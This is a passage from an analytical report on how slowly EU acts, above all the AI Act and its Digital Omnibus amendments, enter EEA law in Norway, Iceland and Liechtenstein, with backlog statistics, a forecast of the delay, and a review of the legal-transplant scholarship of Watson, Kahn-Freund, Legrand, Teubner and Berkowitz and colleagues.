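| Subcommittee members clear the draft within two weeks | 44% | 93% | 64% | 33% |

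A draft needs an answer from all three states, so it can move only as fast as the slowest one. At the subcommittee stage, Liechtenstein cleared 93 percent of drafts on time, but only a third of drafts got through on time overall. Norway was the slowest to return forms despite having by far the largest administration, so small size cannot fully explain the delay.

The fast-track procedure deals with this problem directly, because a routine act no longer has to wait for three separate replies. For other acts, the reform extended the experts' deadline for returning the form from six weeks to sixteen. This was closer to what the states could manage, but did not in itself speed up their replies.

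### The backlog

Since 2016 the best evidence has come from official counts of acts awaiting incorporation. The EEA Joint Committee (2025) counts acts whose EU compliance date has passed, and its progress reports separate out those whose date passed less than six months ago.

| Date | Acts waiting | Less than six months past the EU date | Six months or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 October 2013 | 571 | – | – |
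| 18 August 2014 | 725 | – | – |
| November 2023 | 542 | – | – |
| 2 October 2024 | 561 | – | – |
| 13 November 2024 | 568 | – | – |
| 16 April 2025 | 610 | 246 | 364 |
| 1 October 2025 | 615 | 195 | 420 |
| 8 April 2026 | 595 | 214 | 381 |

Far fewer acts were awaiting incorporation in 2023 than at the peak in 2014. The fast track probably helped, although the 2016 settlement on financial supervision also released a large group of acts. By April 2026 the backlog was again slightly above its October 2013 level. At that earlier date, the EFTA Secretariat was already working on a reform and, according to Cornu and Riegels, the EU was losing patience. The comparison is loose because Cornu and Riegels counted all relevant acts awaiting incorporation, which may include some that did not yet apply in the EU.

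The age of the waiting acts can change even when their total barely does. Of the 610 acts waiting in April 2025, 246 had arrived recently (EEA Joint Committee, 2025). Six months later, the total had risen by only five, but the number of acts that had been waiting for at least six months had risen by 56 (EEA Joint Committee, 2025). Some of that increase had reversed by April 2026.

Norway's foreign ministry gave a lower figure of 556 after the June 2026 meeting. The committee takes its counts from the last list drawn up before a meeting, so part of the fall from 595 may reflect acts it had just incorporated.

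### How long is the wait now?

Dividing the number of waiting acts by the number the committee incorporates each year gives a rough estimate of the current wait. The same method works for any steady queue, such as a shop where 100 people are waiting and the staff serve 50 an hour, which makes the average wait two hours.

The committee incorporated 624 acts in 2023 and 557 in 2024, and its partial counts for 2025 add up to 588. The 595 acts waiting in April 2026 equal about 13 months of incorporations at the 2024 rate, or 12 months at the 2025 rate.

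Both results combine a backlog that contains only late acts with a yearly total that also includes acts the committee incorporated on time, which never joined the backlog. If 16 percent of the 588 acts were on time, as in Frommelt's data, about 494 left the backlog in 2025, and the average wait for a late act was a little over 14 months.

Old disputes raise the average because the disputed acts rarely leave the queue. In May 2026 the EEA Joint Committee listed about thirty acts still under discussion. Leaving them out shortens the estimate by less than a month. The true effect is probably larger, since other acts may be waiting because they depend on a disputed law, as 178 financial acts once did.

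The calculation also assumes that acts enter and leave the queue at about the same rate, which is only roughly true. The EEA Joint Committee's *State of Decision Making in the EEA January – December 2024* reports that EFTA identified 780 possibly relevant acts in 2024 and excluded 128, leaving 652, compared with 557 incorporations. In 2023, 655 acts remained after exclusions, compared with 624 incorporations. The committee has since sped up, incorporating 245 acts between 1 January and 18 May 2026, compared with 194 between 1 January and 8 May 2025. A year or slightly more is a reasonable estimate of the average wait for a late act, but the data do not support a more exact one.

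An average for all acts is also a poor guide to digital law. Of the 557 acts incorporated in 2024, 388 concerned the free movement of goods. Only six were in the field covering electronic communications, audiovisual services, the information society and data protection.

The official yearly total and backlog exclude some rules that take effect on time. In 2024 these included 91 veterinary and plant-health acts, which the three states applied under the simplified procedure. That procedure requires them to act at the same time as EU members and involves no Joint Committee decision.

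### Fifty-five acts from early 2025

EFTA's *EEA JCDs* (2025) lists Joint Committee decisions with their dates of entry into force and the EU compliance date of each act, so readers can calculate the delay for each one. The first thirty decisions of 2025, adopted on 9 January and 7 February, contain 55 acts. Most are technical measures on animal feed, food and biocides.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
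| Acts with no delay | 5 of 55 |
| Acts more than 180 days late | 14 of 55 |
| Median delay | 128 days |
| Mean delay | 229 days |
| Mean delay without the longest case | 164 days |

The longest delay is for a directive that helps countries exchange information about drivers who commit traffic offences abroad. The EU compliance date was in May 2015, and the EEA decision entered into force in August 2025, 3,740 days later. This directive alone raises the mean delay by 65 days. Without it, the median would still be between four and five months.

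Some of the other late acts affect ordinary products. The EU's technical specifications for common charging sockets on phones and other devices were 496 days late, and the renewed approval of the weedkiller glyphosate was 420 days late. A regulation that changed the starting date of certain radio equipment requirements was itself 470 days late.

A quarter of these acts were more than 180 days late, compared with 59 percent in Frommelt's data. This may be partly because the fast track has worked. But the sample is small, consists mainly of routine measures, and includes only acts that had completed the procedure. The exclusion of unfinished acts also helps to explain why the sample's mean is about seven and a half months, while the calculation from the backlog gives a year or more.

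### Late implementation in national law

EFTA's list counts delay up to the date the Joint Committee's decision enters into force. National implementation can then add a second delay. The EFTA Surveillance Authority measures this second delay with the transposition deficit, the share of acts in force under the EEA Agreement that a state has not reported as implemented by the deadline. It wants the deficit to be no higher than 0.5 percent.

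The EFTA Surveillance Authority's *52nd Internal Market Scoreboard of the EEA EFTA States* covers 796 directives and 4,095 regulations in force on 31 May 2023:

| | Iceland | Norway | Liechtenstein |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overdue directives | 15 (1.9%) | 10 (1.3%) | 1 (0.1%) |
| Average delay of overdue directives | 10.2 months | 17 months | 1.1 months |
| Overdue regulations | 185 (4.5%) | 45 (1.1%) | Not measured |

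The scoreboard leaves out regulations for Liechtenstein, where they generally need no national legislation. Liechtenstein's average delay for directives means little because it is based on one directive. Six months earlier, it had three overdue directives, with an average delay of 18 months.

Performance on directives later worsened. On 30 November 2024 the deficit was 2.1 percent in Iceland, 1.2 percent in Norway and 0.6 percent in Liechtenstein, according to the EEA Joint Committee. All three were above the Authority's target, and their average had risen from 1.1 to 1.3 percent in a year.

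These percentages are far below the 84 percent of acts that reached the three states late in Frommelt's data because the two figures measure different things. Frommelt counted every act that had ever been late. The deficit counts only the acts that are late on a particular day, as a share of all acts in force, including many that the states implemented decades ago. A new directive is therefore much more likely to be late than a deficit of 1 or 2 percent suggests.

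It is fairer to compare the backlog with the whole body of EEA law. Frommelt put the number of EEA acts in force in 2019 at about 6,000, and the 595 acts awaiting incorporation in April 2026 equal about a tenth of that. By this measure, the Joint Committee stage leaves a larger gap than national implementation does, even in Iceland. But the delays at the two stages add up, and for overdue Norwegian directives the national delay averaged longer than the whole current wait for incorporation.

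Some acts are held up between the two stages and appear in neither count. At the end of 2024, 18 decisions had been awaiting parliamentary approval for more than six months, and another 31 could not enter into force until other decisions did. The acts in these decisions had left the backlog, but the time limit for national implementation had not started.

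## The AI Act's delayed entry into Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein

The AI Act raises most of the difficulties that delayed earlier EU laws' entry into the EEA Agreement. It gives the Commission direct power over companies, requires new Norwegian legislation, and touches on police work, which the agreement does not cover. The EU also amended it heavily before the three EEA EFTA states had adopted the original text.

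### From the proposal to a missed start date

The Commission proposed the Act on 21 April 2021 and took public comments until 6 August. Norway submitted a national position, although the Commission had not marked the proposal as EEA-relevant. The Council marked it as EEA-relevant in its negotiating position of 6 December 2022, and in autumn 2023 a Norwegian government working group concluded that the Act belonged in the EEA Agreement. This account comes from the digitalisation ministry's "EEA note", an official assessment of an EU act. Europalov's *KI-forordningen om europeisk regelverk for kunstig intelligens* reproduces the version last updated on 2 December 2024.

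The missing label probably caused little delay. The European Parliament and the Council did not reach their compromise until 9 December 2023, and the Act's formal date of adoption is 13 June 2024. By December 2024, two months before the first provisions applied in the EU, the ministry had judged the Act relevant and acceptable and identified the main legal obstacles. It also promised to prioritise quick implementation so that Norwegian rules would not diverge from the EU's.

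Norway's government sent out a draft AI law for consultation on 30 June 2025, with replies due by 30 September. The draft would implement the AI Act in Norwegian law, according to *Ny lov om kunstig intelligens* (2025), the reply from Norway's national human rights institution (NIM). The consultation also covered Norway's ratification of the Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights. NIM supported incorporating the Act. *Fra forordning til etterlevelse*, from the Norwegian lawyers' union Juristforbundet, asked for clear supervision, fair procedures for penalties and more training.

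The law was meant to apply from late summer 2026, shortly after the Act's transparency duties began in the EU. Before the EU adopted the Digital Omnibus, Tranvik, Gaustad and colleagues (2026) wrote in *KI-forordningen kort fortalt*, a guide for Norwegian universities, that it was still unclear when the law and the regulation would begin to apply. On 2 August 2026, the news agency NTB reported that Karianne Tung, then the digitalisation minister, had a new plan to hold a consultation on the Omnibus in the autumn and introduce a bill in spring 2027. Tung added that progress depended on the negotiations with the EU over adaptations and incorporation.

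Torgeir Micaelsen had replaced Tung as minister by mid-September, when Haraldsen (2026), in *Norge trenger en ny KI-strategi*, urged him to begin by writing a new AI strategy. Micaelsen's ministry kept to the first part of Tung's plan and opened the consultation on 30 October. Teige (2026) notes in *Europe's AI Delay Reaches Norway* that the consultation does not itself change any Norwegian rule.

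The Omnibus meant that the ministry had to return to the draft law after the original version had already been through a three-month consultation. It is unclear how much of the delay this explains, since the Act had still not been incorporated into the EEA Agreement, and a finished Norwegian bill would not have changed that.

### The position in late 2026

The latest official statement is a ministry note in Europalov's *KI-forordningen* (2026), updated on 12 November 2026. It confirms that the AI Act is not yet part of the EEA Agreement and that the government has not decided when the Norwegian law will implement it.

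The Act therefore does not bind Iceland or Liechtenstein as EEA law either. It requires each country to name its own supervisory authorities, so even Liechtenstein, which can apply most regulations directly, will probably need some national rules.

The three states now need to incorporate the AI Act, the Omnibus and a Commission regulation of 20 July 2026 on how the Commission examines general-purpose models and fines their providers. In the November note, the ministry says it will assess any adaptations to the July regulation as part of the work on the AI Act. The detailed rules are therefore waiting for the main law, much as dozens of financial acts once waited for a settlement on the supervisory authorities.

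### Powers that only the Commission holds

National authorities supervise compliance with most of the AI Act, which fits the two-pillar structure well enough. But for general-purpose models, Articles 88 to 93 give the Commission, acting through the AI Office, exclusive power to supervise providers and enforce the rules. German and French regulators do not have this power, so giving Norway's regulator the same role as theirs would not cover these providers. The ministry concluded in 2024 that the Joint Committee's decision would need an adaptation text.

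The July regulation indicates some of what that text has to cover. The Commission may demand access to a model to evaluate it and, where necessary, require the provider not to log the evaluators' activity. If there is an urgent risk of serious harm, it can take interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before it opens a formal case. The three states must either accept such decisions from the Commission or have an EFTA body make them.

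The ministry expects the July regulation to have little practical effect in Norway, because there are few or no Norwegian providers of general-purpose models. This should make the transfer of power easier to accept, since the Commission would rarely act against a Norwegian company. But Norwegians use foreign models, so if the Commission ordered one off the EU market, someone would need the authority to decide whether it could stay on sale in Norway.

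Article 75 raises a similar problem for finished AI systems. Its original version gave the AI Office the powers of a market regulator over a system built on a general-purpose model when one company had developed both, such as a chatbot sold by the company that trained its model. The ministry regarded this, too, as a transfer of authority that needed an adaptation.

One solution is the model used in financial supervision, in which the EFTA Surveillance Authority formally adopts decisions that an EU body has drafted. The three states would not need to build their own expertise in frontier AI, but the Authority would have little basis for disagreeing with a draft.

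### Police, justice and the Storting

Some parts of the Act may not reach the three states through the EEA agreement, which does not cover police and justice cooperation, border control or foreign and security policy. According to Europalov, the ministry therefore considers that the Act's provisions on law enforcement and criminal procedure fall outside the agreement in principle. It planned to examine with the justice ministry whether those provisions might instead be relevant to Schengen, the separate arrangement on borders and police cooperation to which Norway belongs.

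The Act bars police in the EU from using live facial recognition in public places except in narrowly defined situations, such as fighting terrorism. If the Joint Committee incorporates the rest of the Act but leaves this rule out, the limit will still not apply in Norway unless the country adopts it through Schengen or by its own choice.

The ministry also expected to need an adaptation to the Act's supervision rules, which have to follow the same boundary. These rules give data protection authorities a role in overseeing high-risk systems used by the police, border officials and courts. The Act also refers to the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, which is not part of the EEA Agreement. The ministry did not treat this smaller mismatch as a serious obstacle, because the Charter largely matches the European Convention on Human Rights.

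Norway will also make the decision subject to the Storting's approval under Article 103, because the Act requires new legislation and affects budgets and how public bodies are organised. The Storting can accept or reject the decision but can change almost nothing in it, because Norway must adopt an EU regulation as it stands, apart from the agreed adaptations.

### The AI Office's larger role

The ministry drew up its list of obstacles in 2024. The Omnibus has since made the most difficult one larger.

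The AI Office now has exclusive authority over systems built on a general-purpose model when the same company or corporate group developed both the model and the system. Exceptions include AI in regulated products, critical infrastructure and the courts. The Office's authority also extends to AI systems that are, or are part of, a very large online platform or search engine. It covers the providers of all these systems, but covers users only if they belong to the provider's corporate group.

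The rule on platforms creates a new complication for the EEA because it depends on the list of very large platforms designated under the Digital Services Act. The three states were still negotiating that Act in August 2026. The negotiators may have to settle the two laws together, or write an adaptation that lets the AI rule work without the Digital Services Act. Either option would tie the AI Act more closely to a dispute that has already lasted years.

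The Omnibus also sets out in much more detail what the AI Office can do to a company:

- Its officials may enter business premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and seal rooms. National authorities must help if the company resists, with the police if necessary.
- It may order changes to a system, impose fines, and add daily penalties of up to 5 percent of average daily income or turnover until the company complies.
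- It is responsible for checking certain high-risk systems before they go on sale, although approved testing bodies do the actual work.

A national judge who authorises an inspection may review whether it is arbitrary or excessive, but not whether it is necessary. Only the EU's Court of Justice can review the legality of the Office's decision. In the EFTA pillar, the EFTA Court would normally carry out this kind of review. The fines go into the EU budget, and cases in the three states would also need a different arrangement for them.

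These powers resemble the Commission's powers in competition cases more than anything in the original Article 75. The resemblance helps supporters of incorporation, since the EEA has divided competition cases between two authorities for decades. But wider powers also make it harder to argue in Norway or Iceland that the transfer of powers is small, and constitutional lawyers in both countries have questioned whether the transfers under earlier laws were small.

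Central supervision still has a good practical argument in its favor, because a company that offers the same assistant in thirty countries would otherwise face thirty regulators, most of them with few specialists. National authorities keep some influence, since they can ask the AI Office to act against a company, and the Office must say within four months whether it will. An adaptation could presumably give Norwegian, Icelandic and Liechtenstein authorities the same right.

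### The postponed duties

The Omnibus also postponed the duties for high-risk systems. The start date for stand-alone systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that already have their own safety legislation, it moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first of the original dates.

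The EU (2026) explains in the preamble that technical standards, other guidance and the national authorities that would supervise the rules were all late. Companies would have had to prove compliance without the standards meant to show them how. Teige reports that the Norwegian consultation paper gives much the same reasons. Micaelsen has presented the changes more positively, as simpler requirements and better opportunities for businesses to test new products.

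Raposo (2026) is more critical in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*. Raposo thinks the Act regulates too much and demands too much of high-risk systems, and argues that the changes are more cosmetic than real and mainly give the EU more time. For the three EEA EFTA states, the extra time shortens the period when the Act applies in the EU but not there, without bringing them protection any sooner.

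The postponement also increases the number of systems that are exempt from the duties altogether. A high-risk system already on the market before the relevant date must comply only if its design changes significantly after that date. The provider may keep selling new units of the same model if the first unit was lawfully on the market in time. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A recruitment tool launched in the EU in 2027 can therefore remain outside the rules for years, whereas under the original timetable it would have had to comply from the start.

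Other rules became weaker before they reached Norway. From 2 February 2025, companies in the EU had to ensure that their staff had a sufficient understanding of AI. Since July 2026, they have only had to take measures to support that understanding, without guaranteeing any particular level. If the Joint Committee incorporates the amended text, the stricter duty will never apply in the three states.

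### The window for each part of the Act

There is no official start date, so the table assumes that the EEA decision and the Norwegian law both take effect on 1 January 2028. It also shows what would happen if that date slipped by a year. Months are rounded.

| Part of the Act | EU compliance date | Already open on 5 December 2026 | Window if Norway starts on 1 January 2028 | Window if Norway starts on 1 January 2029 |
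|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original bans | 2 February 2025 | 22 months | 35 months | 47 months |
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | 16 months | 29 months | 41 months |
| Transparency duties | 2 August 2026 | 4 months | 17 months | 29 months |
| Bans on AI that makes non-consensual sexual images or child abuse material | 2 December 2026 | 3 days | 13 months | 25 months |
| Stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 | Not open | 1 month | 13 months |
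| High-risk AI in products | 2 August 2028 | Not open | None | 5 months |

The longest window is for the practices that the EU considered harmful enough to ban outright, because the EU applied those bans first. It did so because they were urgent and, presumably, because a ban needs less preparation than a system of testing and certificates. A receiving state that adopts the whole Act on one day loses the benefit of having the bans earlier than the other rules.

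If the Omnibus had not postponed the EU's high-risk rules, a Norwegian start on 1 January 2028 would have come 17 months after the EU's for stand-alone high-risk systems and five months after it for AI in products. The postponement removes almost all of that delay.

Providers of AI content generators that were on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December 2026 to add machine-readable marks to the output, so the window for this duty is 13 months. The Commission could not fine providers of general-purpose models until 2 August 2026, so the window for fines is 17 months, compared with 29 for the duties themselves. If the Joint Committee leaves provisions out of the EEA Agreement, perhaps including the limits on police use of facial recognition, the window for those provisions has no end date.

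The effect of the one-month window for stand-alone systems may depend on whether the EEA decision adapts the cut-off for existing systems. If the decision moves the cut-off to the Norwegian start date, a provider could launch a recruitment tool in Norway in December 2027 and keep selling the unchanged design there for years without meeting the high-risk duties. If it keeps the EU's cut-off, the gap closes after a month.

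The target of 1 January 2028 is achievable but leaves little room for another disagreement. The last parliamentary approval would have to arrive in November 2027. Well before that, the Council would have to agree to the adaptations, and the Joint Committee would then have to adopt the decision. The three states and the Commission would therefore have to agree on a text by about spring or early summer 2027. Norway plans to have its bill ready then, which makes the target more realistic.

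### What the 904-day median predicts

The government's plans describe how the process should go. Another way to forecast is to look at how long similar cases took, which is called reference-class forecasting. The closest group in Frommelt's data is acts with special institutional requirements, half of which took more than 904 days to incorporate.

The Act was adopted on 13 June 2024, and the 904th day after that was 4 December 2026. Three weeks before that day, the Act was still outside the EEA Agreement and adaptations were being assessed, so it is almost certainly in the slower half of its class.

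Norway aimed to have the AI Act in force as Norwegian law by late summer 2026, only about 810 days after the Act's adoption. That schedule had to cover both the Joint Committee and the Storting, but the median act of its kind takes longer than that to complete incorporation alone. In 2025, the median would have been a useful warning that the schedule was optimistic, especially for such a demanding act.

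It is much less useful for predicting what happens next. A median gives the halfway point for the whole group, not the remaining wait for an act that has already passed it. That requires the rest of the survival curve or an assumption about its shape. The simplest assumption is that every waiting act has the same chance of incorporation each day, however long it has waited. The chance of incorporation within the next *t* days is then

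**P = 1 − 0.5^(t/904)**

On this assumption, the AI Act has about a 26 percent chance of taking effect in Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein by 1 January 2028, 393 days after 4 December 2026. There is an even chance that it will still not have taken effect there on 26 May 2029.

These figures deserve little weight. The daily chance may fall over time, because easier cases are settled first. It may also rise when a government has a bill ready and an EU partner that is losing patience, as seems to be the case here. Many acts in the reference class probably concerned finance and waited for the same constitutional settlement, so they are not hundreds of independent examples. If the count started from the first EU compliance date, the 904 days would end on 26 July 2027, and the Act would not yet be unusually slow.

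Even if the class is a good one, the comparison has another limit. The 904 days end with incorporation, but the law doesn't protect people in Norway until it takes effect there, and parliamentary approval can add months. 1 January 2028 looks closer to the early end of the plausible range than to the middle, and the right-hand column of the table is worth taking seriously.

### Emotion recognition at work under Norwegian law

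Tung argued that older, technology-neutral laws still applied, so the delay did not leave AI unregulated. A practice banned by the Act is a better test of this claim than the Act as a whole.

Suppose a call centre in Oslo buys software that scores workers' moods from their voices. In the EU, the AI Act has banned emotion recognition in the workplace since 2 February 2025, except for medical or safety reasons. Employers may not use such a system, and companies may not sell one for that purpose. The maximum fine for breaking one of the Act's bans is 35 million euros or 7 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

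In Norway, the employer would have to comply with at least two older laws. The Working Environment Act allows an employer to monitor workers only if the business has an objective reason for it and the burden on them is not disproportionate. The employer must also discuss the measure with the workers' representatives. The GDPR requires a lawful basis for recording and analysing the voices, and would normally require the employer to assess how the monitoring affects privacy. The workers' consent would rarely count as a lawful basis, because employees are seldom free to refuse their employer. The data protection authority could order the call centre to stop and could fine it up to 20 million euros or 4 percent of worldwide turnover.

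A permanent mood score for every worker would probably fail these tests. To that extent Tung was right, and an employer who treated the lack of an AI law as permission would run a considerable legal risk.

But the older laws leave more open to dispute. The call centre could say that it needs the scores to train staff, or that managers see only the average for each team. Someone would have to complain, and an authority or court would have to weigh the employer's reasons against the workers' interests. The result might differ between workplaces. Under the AI Act, the only questions are whether the system infers emotions from a voice or another biometric signal and whether the medical or safety exception applies.

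The seller's position differs even more, because Norwegian labour law regulates the employer and data protection law mainly regulates whoever decides how to use the workers' data. A company that only sells the software may have no duty under either law to keep it off the market. If the call centre loses its case, the seller can still offer the same product to another call centre.

EU countries already had the GDPR when they agreed to the ban, so their decision shows that they wanted a firmer rule than case-by-case assessment. It does not prove that data protection law was failing, since legislators sometimes add rules they do not need. But Norway has the same data protection law that EU countries considered insufficient.

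California, like the EU, is ahead of Norway on this point. *Nye KI-regler* (Funderud, 2026) reported in October that California had banned employers from using AI to interpret workers' emotions, and that the ban would soon come to Norway too, with exceptions. Given the dates above, "soon" may be optimistic if the Norwegian ban depends on the AI Act.

The ban also covers education, where some institutions are already preparing for the Act. Tranvik and colleagues advise universities to learn the rules before they become binding, and report that 72 percent of Norwegian students used AI often or sometimes in their studies in 2025. Most of that use does not involve emotion recognition, but it means universities will have made many decisions about AI before the law takes effect. They can follow the Act voluntarily before then, but a student could not invoke it against them.

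Norway can also legislate on its own while it waits for the AI Act. On 5 October 2026, the digitalisation ministry announced plans for a temporary ban on AI glasses in selected places and for an expert group to advise on permanent national rules (Digitaliserings- og forvaltningsdepartementet, *Vil innføre midlertidig forbud mot KI-briller*, 2026). The ministry evidently did not think technology-neutral law was enough for the glasses. A national ban on emotion recognition by employers would raise similar questions, and Norway could pass one without deciding who supervises general-purpose models.

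## How rules change when another country adopts them

Measuring the window by two compliance dates assumes that the receiving jurisdiction ends up with the same rule as the source. Legal scholars have disputed that assumption since the 1970s. A country may adopt a weaker version of a foreign law, or adopt the full text and never apply it. Either way, people there still lack some of the protection after the official compliance date.

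### Borrowing and political power

The legal historian Alan Watson started much of the modern debate with *Legal Transplants* (1974), which challenged the widespread belief that a society and its law are closely connected. Legrand's *A impossibilidade de "transplantes jurídicos"*, an essay first published in English in 1997, quotes one of Watson's examples before attacking it. In that example, rules on married couples' property passed from the Visigoths to the Iberian Peninsula, from Spain to California, and from California to other western US states. The rules survived each move even though these societies had little in common.

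According to Teubner's *Legal Irritants* (1998), Watson thought that countries copy each other's rules because lawyers, who must argue from authority, would rather adopt a foreign rule than invent one. Watson later added that copying spares lawmakers the trouble of thinking. He did not claim that the copied rule was always the best one for the country adopting it.

Watson's evidence is strongest for private law, such as contracts and property. Teubner cites William Ewald's research on the American Revolution, which roughly confirmed Watson's view for private law but contradicted it for public law, where political events changed the rules directly. This seriously limits how well Watson's view applies to AI laws, because an AI law that creates regulators, inspections and fines is mostly public law.

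Otto Kahn-Freund, a labour lawyer at Oxford, was more cautious about borrowing. His *On Uses and Misuses of Comparative Law* (1974) compares the easiest transfers to fitting a carburettor into another car, where it only matters that the mechanic does the job properly, and the hardest to a kidney transplant, which the new body may reject. Most rules fall in between.

Montesquieu argued in the eighteenth century that a nation's laws depend on its climate, religion, customs, economy and government, and so would rarely suit another nation. Kahn-Freund thought that in industrial countries most of these obstacles had shrunk while the political ones had grown. England's 1969 divorce reform, for instance, borrowed even details from Australia and New Zealand, although divorce law seems bound up with religion and morals. A lawmaker should therefore ask how far a foreign rule depends on a distribution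 of power that their own country does not share.

Kahn-Freund's main cautionary example was Britain's Industrial Relations Act 1971. It borrowed heavily from American law on trade unions, including rules that treated agreements between unions and employers as contracts. American agreements were usually formal documents for a single workplace, while British ones were often stages in continuous bargaining and relied on unwritten custom. The Act also gave a court the power to decide which union an employer should recognise. In the United States a regulatory commission made that choice, but Kahn-Freund thought that in Britain's parliamentary system ministers should answer to Parliament for it.

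Kahn-Freund gave this assessment in a 1973 lecture and predicted that Britain would reject much of what it had borrowed. Parliament repealed the Act a year later, after fierce union resistance and a change of government. It kept the protection against unfair dismissal, which had come from German law through an international labour recommendation. Kahn-Freund had listed rules that protect individual workers among the easier ones to transfer.

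Teubner objects that Kahn-Freund, writing during the Cold War, exaggerated the importance of politics, and that some rules are tied much more closely to a country's economy, technology or health system than to its politics. His correction is fair for contract law, but Kahn-Freund's test fits the AI Act's history in the EEA fairly well. The main obstacle there has been who may inspect and fine a company, much more than what the company must do.

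### The same words and a different rule

Legrand denies that rules can move between countries at all. In his view, a rule consists of words and the meaning that lawyers and judges give them, and their habits of interpretation come from their language, upbringing and training. A country can copy another's words, but its own lawyers and judges will give them a new meaning, so the result is a different rule.

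His best example is the English case *O'Reilly v Mackman* (1982), in which the House of Lords, then the highest court, drew on the French division between public and private law. It held that people with a public-law complaint against an authority had to use a special procedure, judicial review, instead of an ordinary lawsuit. The division had made sense in nineteenth-century France, which had judges with expertise in administration and a distinct idea of the state. England had neither, and its lawyers were left arguing about which cases were public and which were private.

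Teubner finds much of this persuasive but asks how Legrand would explain the many quick, smooth transfers between Western countries. Legrand's evidence is thin for such a sweeping claim, and he concedes that one of his criticisms of Watson has yet to be proved empirically. Watson replied that he had long accepted that a rule changes when it moves to another country, and that he and Legrand were using the word "transplant" in different senses.

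If Watson is right about that, much of the dispute is about words. In practice, how much a rule's meaning shifts probably depends on its wording. Two authorities have little room to disagree about a fixed date or a maximum fine, but they could easily disagree about whether the design of an existing high-risk AI system has changed "significantly", which decides whether the AI Act's duties apply to it.

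Teubner calls a borrowed rule a "legal irritant" because he thinks it sets off changes in the receiving legal system, and that system then changes the rule. He prefers this term to "transplant", which he thinks wrongly implies that the rule can only be accepted or rejected. His example is a European directive on consumer contracts, under which a term is unfair if, contrary to good faith, it causes a significant imbalance to the consumer's detriment. German lawyers had spent most of a century building good faith into an elaborate system of duties and exceptions, but English judges had called a duty to negotiate in good faith "inherently repugnant to the adversarial position of the parties". Teubner guessed that English judges would now develop good faith case by case, looking at relationships such as landlord and tenant, and that the directive would therefore create new differences within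 Europe despite being meant to unify it.

Teubner made his guess before there was much case law to test it. When the House of Lords considered the good faith rule in 2001, in a dispute over a bank's interest charges, Lord Bingham explained good faith as fair and open dealing. The court did not develop anything like the German system, and this supports Teubner's guess. But a consumer mainly wants to escape the unfair term and may not care which doctrine the judge uses. Differences in legal reasoning affect the window of uncovered AI deployment only when they change who is protected, and Teubner's argument does not show how often that happens.

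### The transplant effect

These four scholars argued mainly from cases. In *Economic Development, Legality, and the Transplant Effect*, Berkowitz, Pistor and Richard (2001) tried to measure the effects of borrowing legal systems in 49 non-socialist countries. They treated ten as "origins" that had developed their modern legal systems largely by themselves: England, France, Germany, Austria, Switzerland, the United States and four Nordic countries, including Norway. The other 39 had got theirs from abroad, mostly in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries.

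They then divided the receiving countries by how the law had arrived. A country counted as receptive if it had adapted the foreign law to local conditions, or if its people already knew the law's basic principles. Japan qualified because its reformers studied several foreign systems, started from French drafts, chose a mainly German civil code and left room for local custom. Settler colonies such as Australia qualified because the colonists brought English law with them. They classed 11 countries as receptive and 28 as unreceptive.

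Colombia was one of the unreceptive countries. It copied Spain's commercial code of 1829 almost blindly and dropped the requirement that the state approve each new corporation, apparently without considering the effect on business. At the end of the century it copied Chilean law and made approval compulsory, after most other countries had relaxed the requirement.

To measure how well legal institutions worked, which they called legality, Berkowitz and colleagues combined five survey scores from 1980 to 1995, each running from zero to ten:

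**Legality = 0.381 × efficiency of the judiciary + 0.578 × rule of law + 0.503 × absence of corruption + 0.347 × safety from expropriation + 0.384 × safety from broken government contracts**

The weights come from a statistical method based on what the five scores have in common, and the resulting scale runs from zero to about 22. Unreceptive countries scored about 3.0 points lower than the rest, after adjusting for the family of law and for membership of the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries. That gap is 70 percent of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how much scores vary between countries. Receptive countries scored about as well as the countries where the laws originated. French law was associated with a smaller drop of about 2.1 points.

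The link with income was indirect, through legality. Each point of legality was associated with an increase of 0.329 in the natural logarithm of income per head, so a loss of 3.017 points corresponds to a fall of about 0.99. Since e^−0.99 is roughly 0.37, predicted income is about 63 percent lower, a difference large enough to warrant suspicion as well as interest.

The effect of receptivity is hard to separate from that of OECD membership. Of the 21 receptive countries, 18 were members, compared with four of the 28 unreceptive ones, so any attempt to separate the two influences depends heavily on the seven exceptions. Berkowitz and colleagues report that their result holds under a less restrictive treatment of membership, and they suggest that borrowing laws badly may itself have kept countries out of the OECD.

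Colonial history is harder to account for. Many unreceptive countries received foreign law from an occupying power that also took land, wealth and political control, any of which could have damaged later institutions. Settler colonies differed from other colonies in much more than their familiarity with English law. Knowing how a reform turned out may also bias whether it is classified as an "informed choice". Berkowitz and colleagues tested other classifications of doubtful cases, such as the United States, but they had no data on how well the earlier legal systems had worked. Nobody knows how the same countries would have fared without borrowing.

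Their study also concerns whole legal systems, so it cannot predict what will happen to a single modern statute. Still, its findings make it plausible that a law works better when judges, officials and the people it covers understand it and have a reason to use it.

### What can change

A receiving country can alter the text of a rule, the institution behind it or the way officials apply it.

| Change | Example | Effect on the window |
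|---|---|---|
| Provision dropped | Colombia omitted state approval of corporations from its copy of the Spanish code | Stays open for that provision |
| Supervisor replaced | Britain gave a court decisions that an American commission made | Depends on when, and how, the new body acts |
| Penalty weakened | Britain's unfair dismissal law of 1971 offered compensation, whereas German law normally gave the worker the job back | Closes on paper, with less reason to comply |
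| Definition altered | India's data protection law covers only digital data, whereas the EU's also covers organised paper files | Stays open for whatever falls outside the new definition |
| Same words applied differently | Britain copied the phrase "national origin" from American civil rights law | May remain partly open without anyone noticing |

The last row concerns the Race Relations Act 1968, which Kahn-Freund uses to show that social conditions can still affect borrowed law. The House of Lords held in 1972 that the phrase "national origins" did not cover a person's current nationality, so the London borough of Ealing could restrict its housing list to British subjects, even though the words had come from a law against discrimination.

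Some changes make a rule stricter, and others, including many adaptation texts in the EEA, are harmless adjustments. Berkowitz and colleagues see adaptation as a good sign because it suggests that lawmakers understood what they were borrowing. But a government that understands a foreign law well may adapt it to avoid the parts it dislikes. The adapted law might work smoothly and still protect people less than the original.

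### Three data protection laws

The EU's GDPR has influenced legislation on every inhabited continent. Brazil, Kenya and India all drew on it but kept different parts.

| | Brazil | Kenya | India |
|---|---|---|---|
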